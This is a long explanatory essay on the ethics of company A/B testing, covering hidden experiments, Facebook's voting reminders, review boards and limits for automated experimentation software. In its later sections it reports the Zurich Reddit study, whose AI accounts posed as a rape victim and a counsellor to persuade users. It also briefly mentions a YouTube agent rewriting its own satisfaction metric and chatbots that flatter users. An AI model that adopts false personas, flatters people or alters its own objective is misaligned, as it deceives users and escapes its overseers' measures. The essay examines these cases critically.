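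If a startup knows how its early users differ from its intended customers, it can partly correct its test results for the difference. Suppose 90% of its testers are under 35, but half its intended customers are older. A change worth +2 to younger people and −1 to older ones will show an average gain of 1.7 in the test. Weighting the two age groups equally reduces the gain to 0.5. This estimate is much less certain because half of it depends on the 10% of testers who are older, and weighting can't help at all if the test includes no older people.

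Problems that early users have with a product are more likely to recur among new customers than their successes are. If early users can't find the cancel button, later ones probably won't either, but a page that enthusiasts use easily may still confuse much older people. When a startup enters a new country or starts selling to an older age group, it should watch a few of the new customers use the product and repeat the tests whose results could cause them to lose money or access.

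## Secrecy, public trust and the power of companies that experiment

A company can run a hundred tests that are each acceptable and still leave its customers worse off. Suppose a shop blocks any change that lowers customer satisfaction by more than 1%. Over two years it launches 30 changes that each raise sales and lower satisfaction by 0.5%. Every change passes, but together they cut satisfaction by about 14% (0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86). LinkedIn noticed this kind of build-up only because it had kept 2% of its members out of more than 100 experiments. For a startup with 2,000 users, 2% is 40 people, too few to show much. The startup could instead keep a working copy of last year's product and ask ten customers which version they would rather use.

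When tests run at the same time, their versions combine. Ten tests with two versions each make 1,024 possible products, so a startup with 2,000 users has, on average, about two people on each. Probably no employee has ever seen the exact product that a given customer is using.

### What companies know and customers don't

Sellers have always tried to find out what makes people buy. Focus groups and surveys, as Dickinson points out, are expensive and allow a limited number of attempts, but a company can keep testing new designs on its website. It can also keep using what it learns after a test ends. StubHub, for example, showed fees late to everyone after its ten-day test.

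A customer sees one version of a page and usually doesn't know there was another, so she can't learn which designs work on people like her. Researchers can learn some of this if companies share their data. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, which covers 2,732 tests by 252 online retailers, found that price promotions had some of the largest effects.

For a time, outsiders could read many companies' test plans. Websites that used Optimizely's testing software sent every visitor's browser a script listing their experiments and the groups of visitors each one targeted. In *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, Reisman used an automated browser to visit the home pages of the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016 and collect these scripts. He found 3,306 sites using Optimizely and about 51,471 experiments on them. Some of these were only bug fixes, and others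 had names such as "delete me", so the total overstates the number of real tests. It also leaves out every site that used other software.

At least 17 news sites tested headlines. Some *New York Times* readers saw "Turkey's Prime Minister Quits in Rift With President", while others saw "Premier to Quit Amid Turkey's Authoritarian Turn". Two readers could disagree about the news without realising they had read different headlines. A fitness-tracker company listed six internet addresses whose users spent more than $1,000, and tested "learn more" against "buy now" on those users. Two charities tested different default donation amounts on their forms.

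For *Who's the guinea pig?* (2019), Shan Jiang, John Martin and Christo Wilson audited 575 websites that ran Optimizely. They examined how the sites divided up their audiences, and looked closely at cases involving political content, price discrimination and advertising campaigns. Like Reisman, they could see only what Optimizely's software exposed.

### Whether outsiders can detect tests today

Outsiders can still detect some tests. Optimizely tells customers to install its web-testing product by pasting code into their pages, and visitors can inspect code that runs in their browsers. Conversion Sciences, a marketing agency, warns that competitors can see live tests, and says that Convert.com, another testing vendor, obscures their details. A company can hide a test more thoroughly by selecting each visitor's version on its own servers, because the browser then receives only the finished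 page.

An auditor who can't read the code can compare what different visitors receive. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes a tool that does this with simulated users. For example, one group visits websites about substance abuse while the other doesn't, and the tool compares the ads Google shows them. Researchers at Northeastern University compared search results across devices and found that Home Depot steered people on phones towards more expensive products.

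An auditor who visits a site repeatedly from fresh browsers can easily find a random test if a large share of visitors get the new page. If a shop splits visitors evenly between two pages, eight visits have a 99% chance of turning up both. If only 1% of visitors get the new page, the auditor needs about 300 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When software writes a page for each visitor, every visit may look different, so the auditor can't tell an experiment from ordinary personalisation.

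Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), approved researchers in the European Union can request A/B test results from the largest online platforms and search engines. They have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), but only for research on risks to society as a whole, and only for data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. No startup comes close to that size, so outsiders who want to know what a startup is testing mostly have to rely on what it tells them.

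### Freelancers on a platform that is always testing

Secret tests do more damage when people depend on the product for their income. *The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023) draws on more than a decade of qualitative data from one of the world's largest online labour platforms. At first the platform invited workers to opt in to experiments. Later it enrolled them without telling them, and eventually it was constantly testing many features at once.

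Law in Action's *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* describes a platform that tested different ways of scoring people's work, listing their skills and letting them deal with clients. These changes affected workers' ratings and how much work they got.

Workers had more control over their work during the opt-in period than after the tests became secret. In an article for Imperial College London, Weiss writes that they were frustrated, then apathetic, because features changed without notice and they often could not get a change reversed. They came to feel that the platform saw them as "lab rats or guinea pigs", and eventually accepted this as a normal part of the job.

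A freelancer learns what a platform rewards by trying things. Suppose she rewrites her profile in the same week that the platform tests a new way of ranking freelancers. If she stops getting enquiries, she may blame the new profile and undo a change that was helping. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) found that some freelancers responded to unpredictable scoring by experimenting with ways to raise their ratings, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their response depended partly on how much they needed the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen.

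The later study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much income the tests cost anyone. The platform also increased the number of tests after making them secret, so it's hard to say how much of the workers' apathy came from the secrecy and how much from the constant change. Opaque management is common in this kind of work, though. A 2025 Human Rights Watch report, cited in Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy*, found that gig workers often can't tell how algorithms monitor, pay and fire them.

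A startup can do this kind of harm by itself if people depend on it enough. If a marketplace with only 50 tutors supplies most of their income, a secret change to its search results could leave one of them unable to pay rent. A company that small can also easily write to every tutor before a test, say when the test will end, and give them someone to complain to.

### A reminder to vote

Experiments can also change the behaviour of people who never received the version being tested. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. About 611,000 users saw the reminder without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment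 in social influence and political mobilization*, then checked public records for 6.3 million of these users to see whether they had voted.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with pictures than among those who saw nothing. The standard error was 0.17, so the data are consistent with an effect between about 0.06 and 0.72 points. The reminder without pictures had no apparent effect, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the reminder with pictures.

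Bond and colleagues estimate that Facebook's reminder brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 because a close friend had received it. Nearly all of the people affected indirectly were in the experiment too, since it covered almost every adult American who used Facebook on election day. The result still shows that a message to one person can change what another does. This is a problem for consent, because a user who agrees to a test can't agree on her friends' behalf.

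Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to the reminders and 73.91% among those who were not, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger effect of 0.24 percentage points after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. It estimates that the experiment produced 270,000 extra voters, two-thirds of them through friends. The paper came out more than four years after the election.

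In both studies, Facebook chose at random who would get no reminder, and the researchers measured whether people voted, not for whom. Neither suggests that Facebook favoured a candidate. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain worried about what a company could do with the same tool. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, published in The New Republic, he imagined Facebook predicting users' politics from their "likes" and showing the reminder only to people who supported its chief executive's preferred candidate. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

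The measured effect is large enough for this to work in a very close race. Suppose a company shows the reminder to 2.5 million people in one state who it believes support its candidate, and is right about 80% of them. It reaches 2 million supporters and 500,000 opponents. If the reminder raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, the candidate gains a net 5,850 votes. At the bottom of the range, 0.06 points, the gain is 900. Either gain would have reversed the result in Florida, but hardly any statewide elections are that close. The calculation leaves out the effect on friends, which could make the gain larger, and assumes that people still respond as they did in 2010.

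Zittrain's more troubling point is that the people with the most reason to complain would be those who got no reminder, and they might never know it existed. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* includes two screenshots of Google's home page from 27 October 2020, one with a vote reminder and one without. The screenshots alone don't show whether Google was choosing who saw the reminder.

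He opposed a new law on free-speech grounds and instead proposed that companies volunteer to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. They would promise not to personalise content for their own ideological ends, and might have to keep automatic records of how they used people's data. The records matter more than the promise if somebody outside the company can inspect them.

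A startup with 20,000 users could not tilt a national election this way. Even if they all supported the same candidate, a reminder as effective as Facebook's would add about 78 votes, though that could still decide a town council seat.

### Whether exposure costs a company customers

Evidence that customers leave when they learn about experiments is hard to find. Companies clearly fear that they will. Instacart ended its price tests less than two weeks after they became public, and Facebook apologised for its emotion study. According to Thomke, Facebook also brought in stricter rules, under which a panel of experts in privacy and data security reviews research that goes beyond routine product tests. But these reactions don't show how many customers left.

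Large platforms are also a poor guide for startups, whose customers can usually leave more easily. To measure the risk that disclosure drives customers away, a startup could tell a random half of its new customers about its tests at signup and the rest a month later. If 60% of customers normally stay for a month, 2,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a drop of about four percentage points.

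Announcing an individual test is riskier. The engineer Dan McKinley writes that telling users about an experiment while it was running was "a big mistake", and that people often panic somewhat when a site they love changes. A general notice at signup avoids most of this problem. *The ethics of Web experiments*, by someone who builds testing tools, argues that it makes sense not to publicise experiments, but that companies should discuss what kinds they run and how ethics affects the design, partly because a careless attitude could lead to rules that make any web experiment difficult.

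Findings from company experiments continued to appear after the outcry over the emotion study, even though it gave companies a reason to keep their results secret, since Facebook got into trouble only after publishing. The results of the 2012 voting experiment appeared in 2017, the StubHub study in 2020 and LinkedIn's research on jobs in 2022. ExP Platform, a site run by experimentation specialists, also lists a 2020 paper on what medicine can learn from online tests.

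Companies may still have become more selective about what they release. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) offer firms free expert help with A/B tests in return for sharing the results, but only results "approved by the companies". Counting published papers before and after 2014 would not show whether companies became more selective, because nobody outside them knows how many studies they decided not to publish.

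This secrecy wastes much of the good that experiments can do. Testing protects customers from bad ideas, which is a large part of the case for it in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017). In an Optimizely report covering more than 900 companies, only about one experiment in eight improved the main metric. If each company keeps its failures secret, others will try the same bad ideas on their own customers. Publishing results can also help people protect themselves, as the StubHub study did by showing how revealing fees late in a purchase affects what buyers spend.

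Young companies can publish their experiments too. Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, tested combinations of headlines and images to see which ones people clicked. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) recounts that researchers later released 32,487 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015, for use in fields from political science to statistics. Few startups will have that much data, but any of them could post a page listing what it tested and what failed. Competitors might copy the successful ideas, so a firm could wait six months before posting.

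### When thousands of startups use the same software

A startup that runs five tests a year learns little about what influences people, but software that has learned from other companies' tests can give it knowledge it could never have gathered itself. Xconomy's *Optimizely’s Assault on the One-Size-Fits-All Web* (2012) reports that Optimizely co-founder Dan Siroker wanted a client to be able to say, "This is my goal, you figure out the rest", and have the software draw on what had worked for others.

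Newer tools may not need to test on people. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a system that predicts which version of a page will win and sends simulated shoppers through both. Its developers keep the predictions switched off by default until more data confirm them. Simulated shoppers could find faults without exposing real customers to them. But if the system wrongly favours pages that confuse older people, every client that trusts it may launch one, with no control group to reveal the mistake.

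When many shops use the same software, customers can also be left with nowhere better to go. If one shop uses a misleading countdown, people can buy elsewhere, but a tool that recommends such countdowns to thousands of shops can make them normal, which no single founder could do. Lazyweb's *Which experiment tactics get tested most*, a commercial catalogue whose counts are probably rough, lists 317 tests of countdowns and other urgency messages at 97 companies.

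The harm can be too small for any one firm to notice. Suppose 5,000 startups with 2,000 customers each adopt the same confusing cancellation page, and it makes one customer in 1,000 pay $10 for a month they didn't want. Each startup gains only $20 from two customers, but together they take $100,000 from 10,000 people.

The software company can detect this much more easily than its clients can. Detecting the doubled complaints in the first section's checkout example would take about 16,000 users per version. Together, eight startups testing the same change with 2,000 users on each version would have enough. A software company that collected data on complaints and refunds as well as sales could combine the results, find the harmful design and stop recommending it.

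## Ethical codes and review procedures for company experiments

Review procedures are meant to catch a harmful page before or during a test. A software company that pools its clients' complaint data can stop recommending such a page, but by then thousands of customers may have used it. Universities have long reviewed research on people in advance. Most companies have no legal duty to do so, and those that review their experiments have mostly designed their own procedures.

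### Which tests get a second look

Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, pointed out that an academic who experiments on people must justify the study to a review board, even if the study is meant to help the participants. A company can use the same methods on thousands of customers, to their disadvantage, without asking anyone's permission.

Calo proposed that a US government agency or industry itself commission a set of principles for research on consumers, like those the Belmont Report set out for medicine and psychology. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding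 a refund. Calo did not want to put companies through university review, because they have to work quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors.

Calo called this a thought experiment and expected some companies to game it. But he thought companies would benefit too, because a committee could spot a scandal in advance. After the outcry over Facebook's emotion study, he wrote that Facebook would have fared better with established criteria and a record of when and why someone had approved the study, according to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*. Others have since built on the idea, including Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome in their work on research outside universities, in Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*.

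Facebook set up its own review procedure in 2014. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), an employee must first propose a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine product changes, such as a new button colour. Projects about deeply personal subjects or particular groups, such as people of a certain age, go to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. These projects can start only if the whole group agrees that the benefits, including those to Facebook, are clear and that the possible harms have been addressed. Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva also described the procedure in a law review article, which the Future of Privacy Forum called the first disclosure of its kind. Jackman (2016) does not say how many projects the group has refused.

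*Ethics in Controlled Experiments* (2020), a chapter in Kohavi, Tang and Xu's handbook, offers questions to help everyone from executives to data scientists decide when to seek expert advice. This approach suits a firm with no review committee, but it relies on employees to notice problems in tests they want to run.

The rule for choosing which tests to review may matter more than who reviews them. StubHub's test of showing fees late in the purchase was nominally a change to a web page. Facebook's rule would have allowed a research lead to approve it quickly, because it concerned no particular group and nothing personal. Calo's rule would have required committee review, since hiding a fee is not clearly meant to help customers. But Calo's rule depends on a test's stated purpose, and most teams can describe their change as good for customers. A better rule would be based on what customers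 could lose if the test goes badly.

### Four principles for A/B tests

Polonioli and colleagues (2023) wrote the most detailed ethical framework for A/B tests, adapting four principles from medical ethics. They call their approach "soft ethics", meaning what a company should do beyond obeying the law.

Under the principle of autonomy, people should be able to make their own choices. Polonioli and colleagues worry most about changes to algorithms, because users can see a new button but not a new way of ranking their news. They think informed consent should be a priority for such tests. They also see more risk in changing an algorithm's objective than in adjusting how it meets that objective. For example, a social network changes its product more deeply by switching from predicting "likes" to predicting how many years people will stay than by getting better at predicting "likes". In *The ethics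 of online research with unsuspecting users* (2017), Benbunan-Fich uses the term "C/D experimentation" for tests that alter an algorithm to mislead people, as OkCupid's did. The distinction is useful, but a visible change to a page can also mislead people, as StubHub's fees show.

To make a test fair, a company should assign users at random, so that everyone has the same chance of getting each version. After the test, it should check how the new version affected different groups before launching it. Polonioli and colleagues also advise against tests that users would consider unfair if they found out about them. They call a test unfair when there is clear evidence that one version is better and most users would be indifferent to which they get. Taken literally, this excuses a test when users do care which version they get, presumably the opposite of what they mean.

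The third principle, non-maleficence, is the duty not to harm people. Companies should keep children and other vulnerable people out of tests, as medical trials often do. This is hard because a company may have to collect sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. Excluding these people also leaves the company with no evidence of how a change will affect them once everyone gets it. Beneficence, the duty to do good, is the least demanding of the four principles. Polonioli and colleagues ask only for a basic duty to advance users' well-being, since technology firms have no equivalent of a doctor's oath.

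### Why they reject a single solution

A committee of employees has an interest in approving what the company wants. An outside committee is more independent but slower, and may not understand the subject. Polonioli and colleagues cite a study which found that only 6% of university review boards had adequate tools for reviewing internet research. They also point out that engineers seldom have training in ethics and may see it as red tape. Because no single mechanism solves all these problems, they propose several.

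The proposed committee would include both employees and outsiders. If the outsiders took too long, the employees could approve a test by themselves, provided they all agreed. That would prevent delays, but it would also give employees a reason to send the outsiders difficult cases late or with too little information. Publishing the committee's decisions, as Polonioli and colleagues suggest, would make this easier to notice.

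One proposal is to compensate people in risky tests, for example with free access to premium features. Companies would then have to tell participants about the test, and the cost would discourage unnecessary ones. Academic journals and conferences could reject unethical studies, although this would affect only companies that want to publish. Outsiders could also audit products without the company's permission, as the news organisation ProPublica did when it collected political advertisements from Facebook users' browsers.

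For a startup, the most practical proposal from Polonioli and colleagues is an "A/B test card", a short document with 15 questions about a test's purpose, design and risks. They give more weight to the questions about autonomy and harm than to those about research procedure. A founder could fill in the important parts in half an hour. A founder can still answer dishonestly, but the card leaves a record that an employee, investor or court can read later.

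### What companies do in practice

*Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* observes that companies often review experiments on their live products, but that the formality and standards of these reviews differ. Microsoft's research division built its own ethics framework and submission system for people who study the web, according to Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*.

Sometimes a company consents on its users' behalf. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns how to respond to abusive accounts and was tested on real social network users. Its developers relied on "proxy consent" from the platforms. They argued that asking users would have taken a lot of engineering work, changed users' behaviour and produced an unrepresentative sample. These are fair reasons for not asking abusive users before trying to stop them. But the platform giving proxy consent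 also wants the result, so its permission is weak evidence of what users would have said.

Yaman and colleagues surveyed four software companies and found that employees differed widely on whether users should know about experiments. Most respondents agreed strongly that a company should notify users if it collects personal information, and they generally wanted notification even when the law did not require it. Sixty-five percent of managers agreed that a company should always notify the people in an experiment, but most other groups were undecided. The typical respondent agreed at one company and disagreed at another. Only 17% of those invited took part, and the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour. Still, a firm that leaves notification to whoever runs the test will probably treat similar users differently.

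Lopes and de França surveyed practitioners in Brazil for *Ethical Issues in Continuous Experimentation* and received 11 answers. Respondents considered ethics highly relevant, and most said that their organisations paid attention to confidentiality, privacy and transparency. Factors that the organisations did not consider included social well-being and dignity. With so few answers this is only a hint, but it fits a pattern in which companies take more care to protect users' data than to protect users from other harms.

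### The University of Zurich experiment

A review board may not prevent objectionable experiments, even if it sees every proposal in advance and has no stake in the result. The University of Zurich had such a board, and its researchers still ran one of the most criticised AI experiments on unsuspecting people.

The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In 2024 and 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to reply to these posts and test whether AI could change people's minds. The accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Nobody told the users, and the forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments.

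Some of the accounts used invented personal histories. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A separate AI model guessed people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the replies could be tailored to them. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, and added that it need not worry about ethics.

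The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the wider project in 2024, Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post*. The project was about using AI to reduce political polarisation, and one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers nevertheless said the committee had approved their work.

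According to a journalist's account in the AI Incident Database, the forum's volunteer moderators told its users about the experiment in April 2025, after more than a month of exchanges about it. They also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, telling the moderators that the project offered important insights and that the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also improved its detection tools. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised an investigation, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

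The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study, saying that AI persuasion was too important not to investigate and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. The question is important, but they had other ways to study it. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not agreed. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. The Zurich team could have recruited volunteers who knew that some replies might come from AI.

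The committee foresaw much of the problem. If its advice on the platform's rules had been binding, the experiment could not have gone ahead in this form. Review can still be useful, but a committee needs the power to refuse a study, and someone has to check whether the researchers are following its conditions.

Human approval of every comment did not prevent the harm either. The researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and later said that none advocated harmful positions. But this was the wrong check, because in a forum where people share their experiences, a false claim to have survived rape deceives readers whatever position it supports. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, also asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people there, a harm that reviewing comments one at a time could not have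 caught.

A startup's reviewers would probably be less independent than Zurich's committee, because they may own shares in the company. Their one advantage is that a founder can immediately give them the power to stop a test.

### Why reviewing one test at a time breaks down

All these procedures depend on an employee proposing a particular test. In AI-driven experimentation, there may be no such employee, and the test may not exist until the software creates it.

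Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised this problem in 2016 in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, warning that companies were already trying out autonomous experiments on a massive scale and that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to them. In slides for the paper, they applied the Belmont principles to the software itself, saying it should protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk and distribute that risk fairly. As late as 2020, *Engineering AI Systems* described software that creates and tests its own alternatives as largely an open research challenge, but YouTube and Kuaishou now run systems that do most of this.

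A small firm will find it harder to review chatbot replies than page tests. If software writes 20 versions of a page each week and a person spends ten minutes on each, checking them takes three hours and twenty minutes, which a startup can manage. But it can't check every reply from a chatbot that writes 5,000 a day.

Even when there are few enough tests to review, a test can change after it is approved. A reviewer may accept a risky page because only half of customers will see it for a week, but a bandit algorithm can send 95% of them to it if its early results happen to be good. A reviewer may also approve software designed to increase viewer satisfaction, which then rewrites the formula for measuring satisfaction, as one of YouTube's agents did.

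A series of small, approved changes can add up to a page that nobody would have accepted at the start, so a reviewer should compare each new version with the one the firm first approved as well as with the previous one.

### Setting limits for the software

Reviewers can approve the range of things the software may try instead of approving each test. The simplest way is to let it choose only from versions that people have written. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes a system in which algorithms choose which message each person gets, while a team of behavioural scientists adds new messages when some prove less effective. The algorithms can still choose poorly, but only among messages that someone has read.

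A shop can allow more variety by approving parts instead of whole pages. Five headlines, four pictures and three layouts make 60 pages, but a reviewer has to check only 12 parts. Approved parts can still mislead customers when combined. The headline "Last chance", which is true of a product about to sell out, is false above one with 500 in stock. The reviewer therefore has to write rules for such combinations or look at all 60 pages.

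Recent systems for AI research agents show how a company might enforce such limits. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents that improve AI models can act only through a fixed set of operations, each of which requires certain inputs and leaves a record. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), an agent plans a series of experiments and negotiates the plan with a person before starting. Both systems run experiments on models rather than customers, and neither mechanism was designed to prevent harm to people. The person who reviews the advertising agent's plan mostly weighs its ambition against the computing power it needs, but a company could use the same kind of review to consider how an experiment might harm customers.

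Reviewers can also limit the customer data the software can use. *Ethical Bandits* (2017) uses Yahoo click records to test a method meant to reduce discrimination against minorities by hiding sensitive information from the algorithm while it learns.

A company can limit how many people see a new version before a person has looked at the early results. Suppose a startup with 2,000 users lets its software show each new version to at most 100 of them. At 20 versions a week, that still allows 2,000 exposures, enough to experiment on every user every week. The firm therefore also needs to cap how many unproven versions each customer sees. If the cap is one a month, the software can try only 20 versions a month at 100 users each.

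*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) applies a similar idea to privacy. Outsiders who track which version of a product a person sees can use that to guess her interests. The framework measures this risk for bandits, software that usually shows each customer the version it predicts will suit her but sometimes chooses at random. Random choices make the outsiders' guess less reliable. With two versions and a random choice 10% of the time, customers see the version predicted to suit them 95% of the time, so the version someone sees is strong evidence about her, with odds of 19 to 1. Choosing at random half the time protects customers better, because the odds fall to 3 to 1, but a quarter of them then get the version predicted to suit them less.

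The software running the experiments should not be able to change its own guardrail metrics or trade them against sales. It should also stop a test when a guardrail is breached, without waiting for a person, because a fault that appears on Friday evening can affect customers all weekend.

Small firms need a rule for stopping experiments that works with small numbers of customers. Suppose one customer in 1,000 normally complains about a charge, and the software withdraws any new version after the second complaint. If 100 people use each new version, the rule will wrongly withdraw a harmless one about once in 200 tests. If a fault makes 5% of customers complain, the rule will catch it 96% of the time. But if the new version only doubles the usual rate of complaints, the rule will catch it less than 2% of the time, so automatic stopping does little to protect people from subtle failures.

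A company can accept more false alarms about harm than about sales, because stopping a harmless test loses it some data and a possible improvement, while continuing a harmful one hurts its customers. So it makes little sense to require significance at the usual 5% level before stopping a test that appears harmful.

A useful log records every version, who saw it, which rule allowed it and why the software kept or dropped it. It should also record changes to the metric and to the limits themselves, so that a reviewer can see whether the software or an employee loosened the limits. Someone has to read the log. A startup could have one person review every version before it becomes permanent, which might mean two of the 20 versions in a week. This review comes too late for the people in the test, but it stops a bad page from becoming the starting point for the next round.

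### Trying changes on simulated users

A company can also test a change on simulated customers before any real customer sees it. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes a social network that Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij of the University of Amsterdam populated entirely with AI users. They tried six changes to it, and none did enough to prevent polarisation. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but pushed extreme content to the top. If real users would react the same way, a company could learn about this side effect without showing anyone the extreme posts.

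Törnberg acknowledges that AI-simulated users have biases and limitations. Researchers at the University of Zurich compared how language models and people justify answers to political questions. Most of the models' answers seemed coherent but did not follow human patterns of reasoning, according to Netzwoche's *Sprachmodelle klingen schlüssig* (2026). A simulated shopper may likewise pick the same page as a real shopper but for a different reason, so their choices may differ when the page changes.

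A company can measure its simulator's accuracy on old tests whose results are known, and should compare it with that of a simple baseline. Only a third of tested ideas at Microsoft improved their metric, so a simulator that always predicted "no improvement" would be right two-thirds of the time. Most startups also have too few old tests to measure accuracy reliably. A simulator that picks the better of two versions in eight tests out of ten could have done so by chance, since coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

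An imperfect simulator can still help decide which versions a person should read. Suppose 5 of 100 new versions are harmful, and the simulator classifies both harmful and harmless versions correctly 90% of the time. It would flag about 14 versions, 4 or 5 of them harmful. A person could check those 14 instead of all 100, but the simulator would have about a 41% chance of missing at least one harmful version.

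Simulation also lets a company study risks to people it would be wrong to experiment on. A chatbot developer can create simulated users who are distressed or easily persuaded and see whether the chatbot takes advantage of them. *AExGym* (2024) provides artificial environments for comparing algorithms that change a test while it runs. It reports that experimenters often hesitate to use such algorithms because they fear the downsides. A startup could use a similar environment to see how often its bandit algorithm would show most customers the worse page.

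### Five tests at a ten-person startup

A hypothetical ten-person startup helps adults find language tutors online. It has 20,000 customers, a chatbot that answers their questions, and software that suggests new experiments. The founder sorts the experiments into those that employees can run, those that need review, and those that the firm refuses to run.

| Proposed test | Decision | What the firm does |
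|---|---|---|
| A new button colour | Run | Checks that people with poor eyesight can read it |
| Showing the booking fee only at checkout | Refuse | Tests two clear ways of showing the full price |
| Charging random customers $10 or $12 a month | Review | Sets an end date and refunds the difference |
| A warmer chatbot | Review | Checks its answers as well as its ratings |
| Withholding a scam warning from 10% of customers | Refuse | Gives the warning to everyone |

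The button needs no discussion, because a customer loses nothing by getting either colour. The firm's general notice about experiments is enough.

The fee test would mislead customers to learn something the startup mostly knows, which is a more serious problem than the test's size. StubHub's experiment already suggests that hiding fees raises sales because people choose with the wrong price in mind. Even if the test succeeded, the startup should not launch the page, because the extra profit would come from misleading people.

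Random prices are harder to judge. The price difference is small, the firm chooses at random who pays more, and refunds can remove most of the inequality. Reviewers should ask whether the firm has enough visitors to get a useful result, and make sure the pricing software can't use customers' data.

The warmer chatbot could do harm, because OpenAI's experience shows that people can prefer a model that flatters them. The reviewers could ask the new version 30 questions to which the honest answer is disappointing, such as whether a beginner can pass an advanced exam next month. If it is less truthful than the old version, the firm should not test it on customers. Otherwise, the firm can try it on a small group and ask them later whether the advice was right. A firm whose chatbot comforted people in distress would need their explicit consent to test it on them.

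The scam warning appears when a tutor asks a customer to pay outside the site. The software proposes withholding it from some customers to see whether the warning reduces bookings. This test would measure the firm's loss, not how well the warning protects customers, so uncertainty about bookings does not create equipoise. If the firm doubts that the warning works, it can test the warning on old messages. It can also release two versions and compare how many people avoid the scam with each.

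Two people should review each test, and at least one of them should not benefit if it succeeds. In a firm this small, everyone may own shares, so the founder could ask the founder of an unrelated startup to review difficult cases and offer to do the same in return. Either reviewer should be able to refuse a test, and the firm should record the reason. Founders who review each other's tests may be too lenient, so this is weaker than review by an independent board, but it is stronger than a founder deciding alone.

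### What review costs

Small firms can object that they don't have time for ethics procedures. In the Brazilian survey, all but one of the organisations thought dealing with ethics lengthens delivery times. The objection would be convincing if every test had to go before a committee. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* reports that Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year by 2016. If five experts each spent an hour on every experiment, the reviews would take about 50,000 hours a year, which is the full-time work of about 28 people.

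A ten-person startup runs far fewer tests, and most of them are like the button. Suppose it considers 60 a year. An employee takes five minutes to classify each of 48 tests as harmless, or four hours in total. Two people spend an hour on each of the other 12, which adds 24 hours of staff time. Writing the software's limits takes another day. The total is about 36 hours, or 0.2% of the ten employees' working time. A difficult test may also wait two or three days for a reviewer, which is a short delay for a test that will run for weeks.

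*Research Ethics From the Inside*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a consulting firm with $20 million in revenue that set up formal ethics review after its government clients began requiring approval for its research. The firm was much larger than most young startups, and research was its main business. But a startup that sells to hospitals or schools may face similar questions from its customers, and could answer them with records it already has.

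The larger cost is the money a firm gives up when it refuses a profitable test. Visitors who saw StubHub's fee late spent about 20% more. If the effect were the same at a startup with $50,000 in monthly sales, refusing to hide its fee would reduce those sales by about $10,000. That loss could decide whether a struggling firm survives, especially if its competitors hide their fees, which a voluntary code can't prevent.

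## The laws that apply to a startup's experiments

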